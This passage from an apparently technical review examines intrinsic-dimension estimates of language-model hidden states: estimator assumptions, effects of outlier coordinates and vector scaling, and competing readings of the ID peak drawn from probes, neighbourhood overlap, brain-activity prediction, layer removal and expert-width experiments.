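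This dependence makes GRIDE's confidence intervals too narrow. It is also less clear what population the points represent when they are 1,024 consecutive tokens from one passage than when they are the last tokens of 10,000 texts, which are a sample from all the texts that might have been chosen.

Viswanathan and colleagues checked some of the other assumptions and found that, in several texts, the density around a typical token was roughly constant out to about the 20th neighbour. For one text, they plotted $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log \mu$ and found the straight line that TwoNN requires at every layer of Llama. The same plot for the second and fourth neighbours was curved, and they concluded that GRIDE needs a more sophisticated test. But the ratios follow a Pareto distribution only at $k = 1$, and the GRIDE formula itself predicts a curve at $k = 2$, so the curve does not indicate a problem.

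These profiles differ enough between texts to help classify the texts. A linear classifier that used only the ID at each layer of Llama separated malicious prompts from harmless ones with 90% to 94% accuracy on three datasets. In one dataset, the harmless texts came from the Pile and the attacks from a different source, so the classifier may have detected differences in style or format as well as intent.

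Some studies, such as Mabrok's, pool tokens from many texts. A token's nearest neighbours may then be other tokens in the same passage or the same word in another passage, so the estimate depends on how many tokens each passage contributes. *Less is More*, by Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues, also samples tokens but runs TwoNN separately in different parts of the point cloud. The resulting distribution of local dimensions could reveal differences between groups of tokens that a single estimate hides.

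### A few very large coordinates

Some models have a few coordinates with much larger values than the rest. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest values in Llama-3-8B are only 30 to 40. In layers with such large values, one or two principal components can explain 50% to 90% of the variance, compared with hundreds in models without them.

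A very large coordinate affects Euclidean distance only if it varies between texts. A value of 8,000 in every text cancels when one text's vector is subtracted from another's. A coordinate that varies a lot can account for most of the distance between two typical texts and still have a limited effect on TwoNN, which uses only each text's distances to its two nearest neighbors.

For example, suppose that two typical texts differ by about 1 in each of 4,095 coordinates, which together contribute about 64 to the distance. Suppose also that the last coordinate varies evenly over a range of 1,000, so it dominates most distances. Out of 10,000 texts, about 1,280 will still be within 64 of a given text on that coordinate, and the two nearest neighbours will mostly come from this group. The estimate is then roughly what a smaller sample would give. If three such coordinates varied independently,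 only about 21 texts would be that close on all three, and the large coordinates would largely determine which texts are neighbours.

Centring, which subtracts the mean vector from every hidden state, does not change Euclidean distances or the TwoNN estimate. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation prevents any one coordinate from dominating the distances, but it also enlarges coordinates that contain mostly noise. Scaling every vector to length 1 keeps only its direction.

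The order of scaling and subtracting the mean can matter. For example, the activation vectors of two texts might have large coordinates of 7,500 and 8,500, with remaining coordinates that have a combined length of 64. If we scale the vectors to length 1 without subtracting the mean, both point almost exactly along the large coordinate, and the small difference between them comes mostly from the other coordinates. But if we subtract the mean of 8,000 first, the large coordinates become −500 and 500, and the scaled vectors point in nearly opposite directions.

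Haim and McNamee scaled their vectors to length 1 without centring them, because outliers can distort measures based on variance. The trends across layers stayed much the same, and the results for Mistral became more stable. TwoNN uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, so scaling could affect it differently.

### Euclidean or cosine distance

Cosine distance, defined as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, depends only on direction. Scaling every vector to length 1 and then using Euclidean distance gives the same neighbours but a different TwoNN estimate. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance. Using cosine distance therefore squares the ratio $\mu$, which doubles $\log \mu$ and halves the estimate. For example, an estimated ID of 10 from Euclidean distances between scaled vectors would become 5 with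 cosine distances. A study that reports "TwoNN with cosine distance" should state which calculation it used.

Quemy tested how vector length affects the dimension estimate for language models' embedding matrices. These matrices can contain a group of unusually short vectors. If the other vectors have length $\rho$ and point in unrelated directions, they are about $\rho\sqrt{2}$ apart, but each is only about $\rho$ from the short vectors. A typical token's two nearest neighbours are then both short vectors at nearly the same distance, so the ratio of the two distances is close to 1 and the estimate is too high.

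The table gives some of Quemy's results before and after removing the shortest 10% of vectors. The last column uses all the vectors, each scaled to length 1.

| Model | TwoNN, all vectors | TwoNN, shortest removed | Levina–Bickel, all vectors | Levina–Bickel, shortest removed | Levina–Bickel, scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 14 | 8.8 | 27 | 10 | 11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 16 | 9.3 | 34 | 10 | 10 |
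| Gemma-4 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| K3 | 39 | 19 | 63 | 20 | 17 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 294 | 42 | 754 | 74 | 34 |
| GLM-4.7 | 40 | 17 | 71 | 18 | 90 |

Removing a random 10% instead raised the estimates slightly, so the large drops come from removing the short vectors. Returning a quarter of the removed vectors restored the original inflation in the two models where Quemy tried it. Scaling usually worked about as well as removal. It failed in GLM-4.7 because 485 vectors of almost zero length point in the same direction, so scaling made them nearly identical. Quemy describes this as lowering the estimate, but the reported value rises from 71 to 90, as we would expect when several neighbours are equally far away.

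The same short vectors explain much of the spread in local dimension that Robinson and colleagues found in GPT-2's embeddings. When Quemy ran their test on 4,000 tokens, the median dimension at the smaller radius was 507 with the short vectors and 41 without them. However, the number of tokens for which the test rejected a manifold only fell from three to two.

Nobody appears to have published a similar layer-by-layer comparison for TwoNN on the residual stream. Short vectors near the origin are unlikely to cause the same problem in Pythia-6.9B's last-token clouds, where Schulte and Rügamer found an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. At that similarity, two vectors of length $\rho$ are about $0.63\rho$ apart, closer to each other than to the origin. In Llama and Mistral, the average is about 0.2, so two typical vectors are about $1.26\rho$ apart, farther from each other than from the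 origin. A short vector could therefore become a hub unless each text has much closer neighbours. Recalculating each layer's estimate without the shortest 10% of vectors would show whether they affect it.

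## What the peak and the later fall say about the model's processing

Researchers disagree about which part of an ID profile is associated with meaning. Valeriani and colleagues find semantic content in the low-ID layers after the peak, whereas Cheng and colleagues find that language models first complete an abstract analysis of a text at the peak. Both groups use the profile to identify layers, so their claims don't depend on whether the pointwise dimension really changes with depth.

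### Semantic content after the peak

Valeriani and colleagues tested whether points that are close together at a layer also share a label that the model never received in training. They computed the fraction of each point's $k$ nearest neighbours that have the same label as the point, then averaged this fraction over all points to get the neighbourhood overlap. With 300 equally common classes, random neighbours would give an overlap of about 0.003.

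The protein labels came from SCOPe, a database that groups proteins into families and families into superfamilies. Proteins from different families in the same superfamily are remote homologues, which share an ancestor and have a similar structure but often have very different amino-acid sequences. The test used 10,256 sequences from 288 superfamilies, with $k = 10$. It excluded neighbours from a protein's own family, so a model could not score well just by matching similar sequences. In the ESM-2 protein models, the overlap was absent at the input, rose through the peak, levelled off at about 0.8 on the plateau and fell to about 0.4 by the last hidden layer.

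The image experiment used 300 photographs from each of 300 ImageNet classes, with $k = 30$. The overlap was highest at a relative depth of about 0.4, reaching 0.15 in the smallest iGPT model, 0.27 in the middle one and 0.35 in the largest. The two larger models have their ID minimum near this depth too. In the preliminary experiment on Llama 2 70B, neighbouring film reviews most often shared the same sentiment at the first ID valley, at a relative depth of 0.3.

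These results led to a rule for choosing a layer without labels, which is to use the layer where the ID profile has a relative minimum after the first peak. Valeriani and colleagues tried this rule on a search for related proteins with ProtT5-XL-U50. Looking up each protein's nearest neighbour in a plateau layer instead of the last layer improved accuracy by about 6%, with no further training.

A protein model's last layer is an easy baseline to beat, because its vectors serve to recover missing amino acids. In iGPT, always choosing the layer at 40% of the depth would have worked about as well as choosing the valley between two peaks. The smallest iGPT model makes this fixed-depth rule look plausible, since its class overlap is highest at the same depth even though its profile has only one peak. When a profile has several valleys, as Llama 2 70B's does, we also need a way to choose among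 them.

Valeriani and colleagues compare the model's processing to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from it. On this view, the model first spreads the data out, then compresses them into an abstract code, and finally decodes it to make its prediction. The changes in each protein's neighbours fit this description. Consecutive layers share only about half of these neighbours in the first 40% of ESM-2's layers, but more than 90% on the plateau of the larger models. Most of the reorganisation therefore happens around the peak, and the plateau layers largely preserve the result.

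### Linguistic abstraction at the peak

Cheng and colleagues compared layers with a measure called information imbalance. Take each text's nearest neighbour in space $A$ and find that neighbour's rank in space $B$, counting 1 for the nearest point, 2 for the next, and so on. Averaging these ranks over the $N$ texts and multiplying by $2/N$ gives

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^N r^B_{i,\,a(i)},$$

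where $a(i)$ is the nearest neighbour of text $i$ in $A$, and $r^B_{i,j}$ is the rank of text $j$ among the neighbours of $i$ in $B$. If the two spaces have the same nearest neighbours, every rank is 1 and $\Delta$ is close to 0. If they are unrelated, the average rank is about $N/2$ and $\Delta$ is about 1. With 10,000 texts, a value of 0.1 corresponds to an average rank of 500.

The measure can differ between the two directions. Suppose $A$ is a square with 10,000 points spread evenly over it, and $B$ keeps only each point's horizontal coordinate. Nearest neighbours in $A$ are also close horizontally, so their average rank in $B$ is only about 60. But points with nearly the same horizontal coordinate may be far apart vertically, so the average rank in $A$ of nearest neighbours in $B$ is in the thousands. $A$ therefore predicts the neighbours in $B$ much better than $B$ predicts those in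 $A$.

In Llama, OPT and Pythia, the imbalance from each layer to the first layer peaks near the ID peak. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the layers there no longer contain the information in the model's initial representation of the text. The result doesn't quite establish this, because information can remain in directions that contribute too little to distances to change which points are neighbours. Attention also brings information from the rest of the text into the last-token representation, which should change its neighbours whether or not that information is abstract.

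When two models process the same texts, the imbalance between their ID-peak layers is low, so texts that are neighbours in one model tend to be neighbours in the other. The peak layers of Pythia and OPT, which have the highest IDs, predict neighbours in other models better than those models' layers predict theirs. However, low values also occur outside the peaks. Cheng and colleagues tried three alternative measures, and only linear CKA gave interpretable results, which broadly agreed with the imbalance. One of the other two was the overlap of neighbour lists, which Valeriani and colleagues had used to compare layers.

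To find out what the peak layers contain, Cheng and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property of a sentence from its hidden state at one layer. They gave each probe one hidden layer of 200 units and trained it with five random seeds.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Type | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence Length | Which of five length ranges the sentence is in | Surface | Drops sharply from about the start of the peak |
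| Word Content | Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | Surface | Drops after the first few layers, recovers somewhat after the peak |
| Bigram Shift | Whether two adjacent words have changed places | Syntax | Generally levels off within the peak |
| Odd Man Out | Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | Meaning | Generally levels off within the peak |
| Coordination Inversion | Whether two clauses have changed places | Meaning | Generally levels off within the peak |

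Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, so the classifiers were not simply memorising the examples. OPT is the most informative case because its peak comes later than in the other four models. Its syntactic and semantic accuracies also level off later, and its accuracy on sentence length begins to drop only when the peak starts. In the other models, the peak covers nearly half the network, so an accuracy curve that levelled off at almost any middle layer would match it.

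The three syntactic and semantic tasks all test whether a probe can tell if someone has altered a sentence. A probe might score well on each even if the hidden state encoded only how unlikely the wording was. Cheng and colleagues left out five other tasks from the same collection, three because the probes did well at every layer and two because the results were hard to interpret.

Cheng and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on each layer to detect the sentiment of film reviews and to recognise toxic comments. In both tasks, accuracy levelled off within the ID peak and stayed high in later layers. They measured the peak on unrelated text from the three general corpora, so the agreement does not come from using the same texts for both measurements.

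Cheng and colleagues also compared the peak with how well each model predicts text, measured by its average surprisal. Across 15 combinations of model and corpus, the rank correlation between surprisal and the peak's height was −0.46 ($p = 0.09$). The correlation between surprisal and the relative depth at which the peak begins was 0.65 ($p = 0.01$). Models with higher and earlier peaks therefore tended to predict better. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an early analysis leaves more layers to refine the prediction.

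The 15 combinations are not independent, because they come from five models and each model's peak begins at nearly the same layer on every corpus. With five independent points, a rank correlation of about 0.65 would have a p-value above 0.2. OPT accounts for three of the 15 points, all with a much later onset than the rest, and could alone produce much of the correlation if it also predicts worse. A better test would compare many models from one family that differ in quality but share a tokenizer and training data.

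### Whether the two readings conflict

The two groups divide the profile differently. Cheng and colleagues count the first part of the descent as part of the peak. Valeriani and colleagues say semantic information is clearest at the end of the first peak, and their protein overlap is already rising steadily before the plateau. A layer partway down the descent could therefore count as part of the peak for one group and as compression for the other.

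Their tests also measure different things. A probe can pick out one useful direction and ignore the rest, whereas the neighbourhood overlap is high only if the label strongly affects which points are close together. Suppose 10,000 hidden states vary in 30 directions with a standard deviation of 1, and one further coordinate separates two equally common classes. Its values are centred on −0.5 for one class and 0.5 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each. A linear classifier will get practically every text right, but only about 60% of a typical text's ten nearest neighbours will share its class, compared with 50% by chance.

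If later layers shrink 25 of the 30 directions almost to nothing, the dimension falls from 31 to 6 at ordinary distances. The classifier was already nearly perfect, so it does no better, but almost all of a typical text's ten nearest neighbours now share its class. In this example, the class information is fully available at the peak, and compression makes the distances between texts reflect it. On the same vectors, a probe would support the abstraction reading, while the neighbourhood overlap would support the semantic-valley reading.

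Cheng and colleagues mention the choice of probe and their use of last-token vectors instead of averages as possible reasons for the disagreement. Most of the evidence for the valley also comes from proteins and images, whose training data and labels are very different from those for text.

The kind of data can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama 2 70B result is about text. But that model's first valley is at a relative depth of 0.3, where Llama-3-8B is still within its ID peak, so the two groups may have found sentiment at similar depths in models with different profiles. One could settle this fairly easily by running a linear probe and measuring neighbourhood overlap on the same labelled texts, using both the last token and the average, at every layer of one model.

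If the readings are compatible, the choice of layer depends on the task. The valley is the better first choice for a search based on distances. Any layer from the peak onwards may work for a trained classifier, since the probe accuracies stay high after they level off.

### The peak and the correct answer

Joshi and colleagues connected the profile to a more specific event, the layer where the answer to a multiple-choice question becomes readable. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to get a score for each possible next token. The accuracy at a layer is the share of questions for which these scores give the correct option.

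Joshi and colleagues report that on science questions from the MMLU benchmark, the sharpest rise in accuracy always follows the intrinsic dimension (ID) peak. On COPA, where the model has to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event, accuracy rises as the ID falls. The peak appears only when a model's accuracy is well above the baseline. They interpret the fall as compression just before the model settles on an answer, which they call decisiveness.

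This interpretation is uncertain, partly because the clear hump is in the MLP outputs, while the accuracy comes from the residual stream. The description of the MMLU results is also hard to follow, because it includes both a steady rise in accuracy with no prominent compression and an abrupt rise after the peak. Finally, the logit lens detects an answer only if it is in a form that the output matrix can use, so an earlier layer may already contain the answer in another form that a trained probe could detect.

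In the arithmetic results, by contrast, the larger Pythia models' accuracy began to rise right after the ID reached a low point, not a high one. The last layer's ID was also a poor guide to performance. It correlated negatively with accuracy among Llama models on several datasets, but the correlation disappeared when the comparison included only models that beat the baseline. Joshi and colleagues describe the link between ID and decisions as correlational.

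Some compression near the output may come from the task. In a multiple-choice task with only a few possible answers, the final hidden states need to differ mainly in which letter they make most likely, so the states for prompts with the same answer can move closer together. This would lower the ID without showing how the model reached its answer. Comparing the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form would help show how much of the compression comes from the answer format.

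### Nested sentences

Baroni and colleagues used controlled sentences to test which kinds of linguistic complexity raise the ID. They first found the layers where each model's ID peaks on ordinary text, then used those layers as a reference for three pairs of constructions.

The first pair differed only in the linking word. "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" joins two independent clauses, and replacing "and" with "that" nests the second inside the first. The main test linked four clauses this way. In all six models, the two ID curves overlapped in the early layers and then separated, usually within or just before the peak for ordinary text, but considerably earlier in Qwen. After the curves separated, the nested sentences had the higher ID.

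The second pair compared sentences with a relative clause at the end to versions with the clause in the middle, which are harder for people to process. The harder versions had a higher ID before the ordinary-text peak, but the difference then disappeared, and in four of the six models it reversed. In the third pair, ambiguous sentences tended to have a slightly higher ID than unambiguous ones throughout the network, with no clear relation to the peak.

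Only the first contrast clearly supports the idea that a model builds sentence structure at the peak. This evidence is fairly good because the sentences in each pair share almost all their words and end in the same word, so final-word variety can't explain the gap. The information imbalance between the matched sentences changed at about the same depth. In five of the six models, the nested versions came to predict the flat versions' neighbours better than the flat versions predicted theirs, which fits the fact that the nested sentences contain additional information about who doubts or babbles what.

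The other two contrasts show that a higher ID can appear before the peak or throughout the network. If the peak marks a stage of processing, the model probably doesn't process every kind of linguistic difficulty at that stage.

### Predicting brain activity

Brain recordings of people listening to speech provide a test that doesn't rely on linguistic labels. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) fitted a linear map from each layer's last-token vectors to brain activity and measured how well it predicted new recordings. Three people each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts during functional MRI, which tracks blood flow. Nine others listened to one 30-minute podcast while electrodes recorded activity directly from the brain (ECoG).

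The study used six OPT and Pythia language models and three speech models. It estimated ID separately, with GRIDE, on 10,000 short passages from the Pile for the language models and 10,000 audio clips for the speech models. In both kinds of brain recording, the layers with the highest ID were close to those that best predicted brain activity, usually within one layer and never more than five layers away.

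| Models | Correlation of ID with fMRI prediction | Correlation of ID with ECoG prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Speech models | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| All | 0.72 | 0.43 |

These are rank correlations across layers, and neighbouring layers have similar values, so the number of layers overstates the amount of independent evidence. Still, the location of the maximum rules out the simple explanation that the layers best at predicting text also best match the brain. The language models' next-token prediction improves steadily towards the last layer, while brain prediction is best between 40% and 70% of the way through.

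Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello attribute the match between ID and brain prediction to abstraction. Their probes on the language models support this, since semantic properties are easiest to recover near the ID peak. ID and brain prediction also rose together during the training of Pythia-6.9B, with a correlation of 0.96 for fMRI. But many properties of a model change during training, so this correlation can't show which causes the others to change.

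### What happens when someone changes the model

Correlations between ID and probes, answers or brain activity do not show whether the peak layers are important for the model's output. Removing layers tests this more directly. Baroni and colleagues removed one layer at a time, passing the previous layer's residual stream directly to the next layer, and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token.

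For sentences with linked clauses, removing a layer from the ordinary-text peak clearly lowered agreement in four of the six models. Removal also tended to change predictions more often for nested sentences than for flat ones. In Qwen, removing a layer just after the peak lowered agreement only for nested sentences. In Gemma, the drop came late in the peak and was larger for flat sentences, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. For the other two pairs of constructions, only the layers at the very beginning and end mattered.

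This is causal evidence that some peak layers matter for some sentences, but not that their high ID matters, because removing a layer removes everything it adds to the residual stream, whether or not that contributes to the ID. Cheng and colleagues also cite two 2024 pruning studies, which found that removing late layers, except the last, harms performance less than removing earlier ones. That fits the idea that later layers mostly refine a result from the peak, but it also fits any account in which early processing is harder to replace.

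Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello trained a speech model, WavLM-base-plus, so that its ninth layer predicted fMRI responses better. The layer's ID and semantic content both rose. This shows that training for brain prediction can raise both in one layer of one model, but it doesn't show that raising the ID would improve brain prediction or semantic content.

A second experiment suggests that raising intrinsic dimension (ID) alone does little to improve predictions of brain activity. The researchers gave each word a random vector and passed it through a random projection and sine functions. This produced features with high ID but no learned knowledge of language. Increasing the ID of these features improved their fMRI predictions only slightly, up to a correlation of about 0.04, while the best model layers achieved more than 0.1 with a lower ID. The researchers conclude that high ID is a by-product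 of learning rich features. They also call high ID necessary for good brain prediction, but this experiment shows only that it isn't sufficient.

The most practical use of the zones so far is deciding where a model needs more capacity. Wang and colleagues reasoned that layers with a higher ID might benefit from experts that can represent more directions. They designed narrow and wide layers with nearly the same computation, parameters and communication. In the smaller model, a narrow layer has 640 experts that each take a 352-dimensional input, and a wide layer has 448 experts that each take a 512-dimensional input. They put narrow layers before the cut in the ID profile and wide layers after it, then trained control models with other arrangements.

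| Arrangement | Loss, 3.4B model | Loss, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| All narrow | 2.2391 | 2.1041 |
| All wide | 2.2305 | 2.1038 |
| Narrow then wide, following the ID profile | 2.2234 | 2.0956 |
| Wide then narrow, same cut | 2.2422 | 2.1092 |
| Wide then narrow, same number of each kind | 2.2433 | 2.1088 |

The arrangement based on ID had the lowest loss on held-out text at both sizes. It beat the better uniform model by 0.0071 at the smaller size and 0.0082 at the larger, five to six times the standard deviation across repeated runs of a baseline. Mixing two kinds of layer can't alone explain the gain, because the last control uses the same layers in a different order and had a higher loss. The ID-based arrangement also had a higher average score than the best uniform model on nine question-answering benchmarks, with 52.02% versus 51.39% at the smaller size and 56.87% versus 55.96% at the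 larger.

This is good evidence that putting wide experts later helps, but only weak evidence that ID is the reason. Any quantity that is low in the first third of the network and higher afterwards would have led to the same design. The wide section also includes both the peak and the compression zone, so the experiment can't show how they differ. When Wang and colleagues switched the final layer back to narrow experts, performance got worse, even though that layer has the lowest ID in the wide section. A lower estimate late in the network evidently doesn't mean the layer needs less capacity.

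Using wide experts only around the peak, and narrow ones on both sides, would test the ID hypothesis more directly. So would setting expert widths by a different signal, such as how much the loss rises when each layer is removed.

None of these interventions changes the ID of a language model's layer without changing anything else about the layer. Cheng and colleagues propose constraining the dimension of different layers during processing, which would come closer. For example, one could project a layer's hidden states onto fewer directions and measure how much the predictions worsen. That measurement alone would be hard to interpret, because any such projection removes information as well as dimensions. A control could remove the same amount of variance from the same layer along directions that barely change the ID estimate. If the predictions got much worse only when the ID fell, that would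 be evidence that the dimension itself matters, especially if the effect was larger at the peak than elsewhere.
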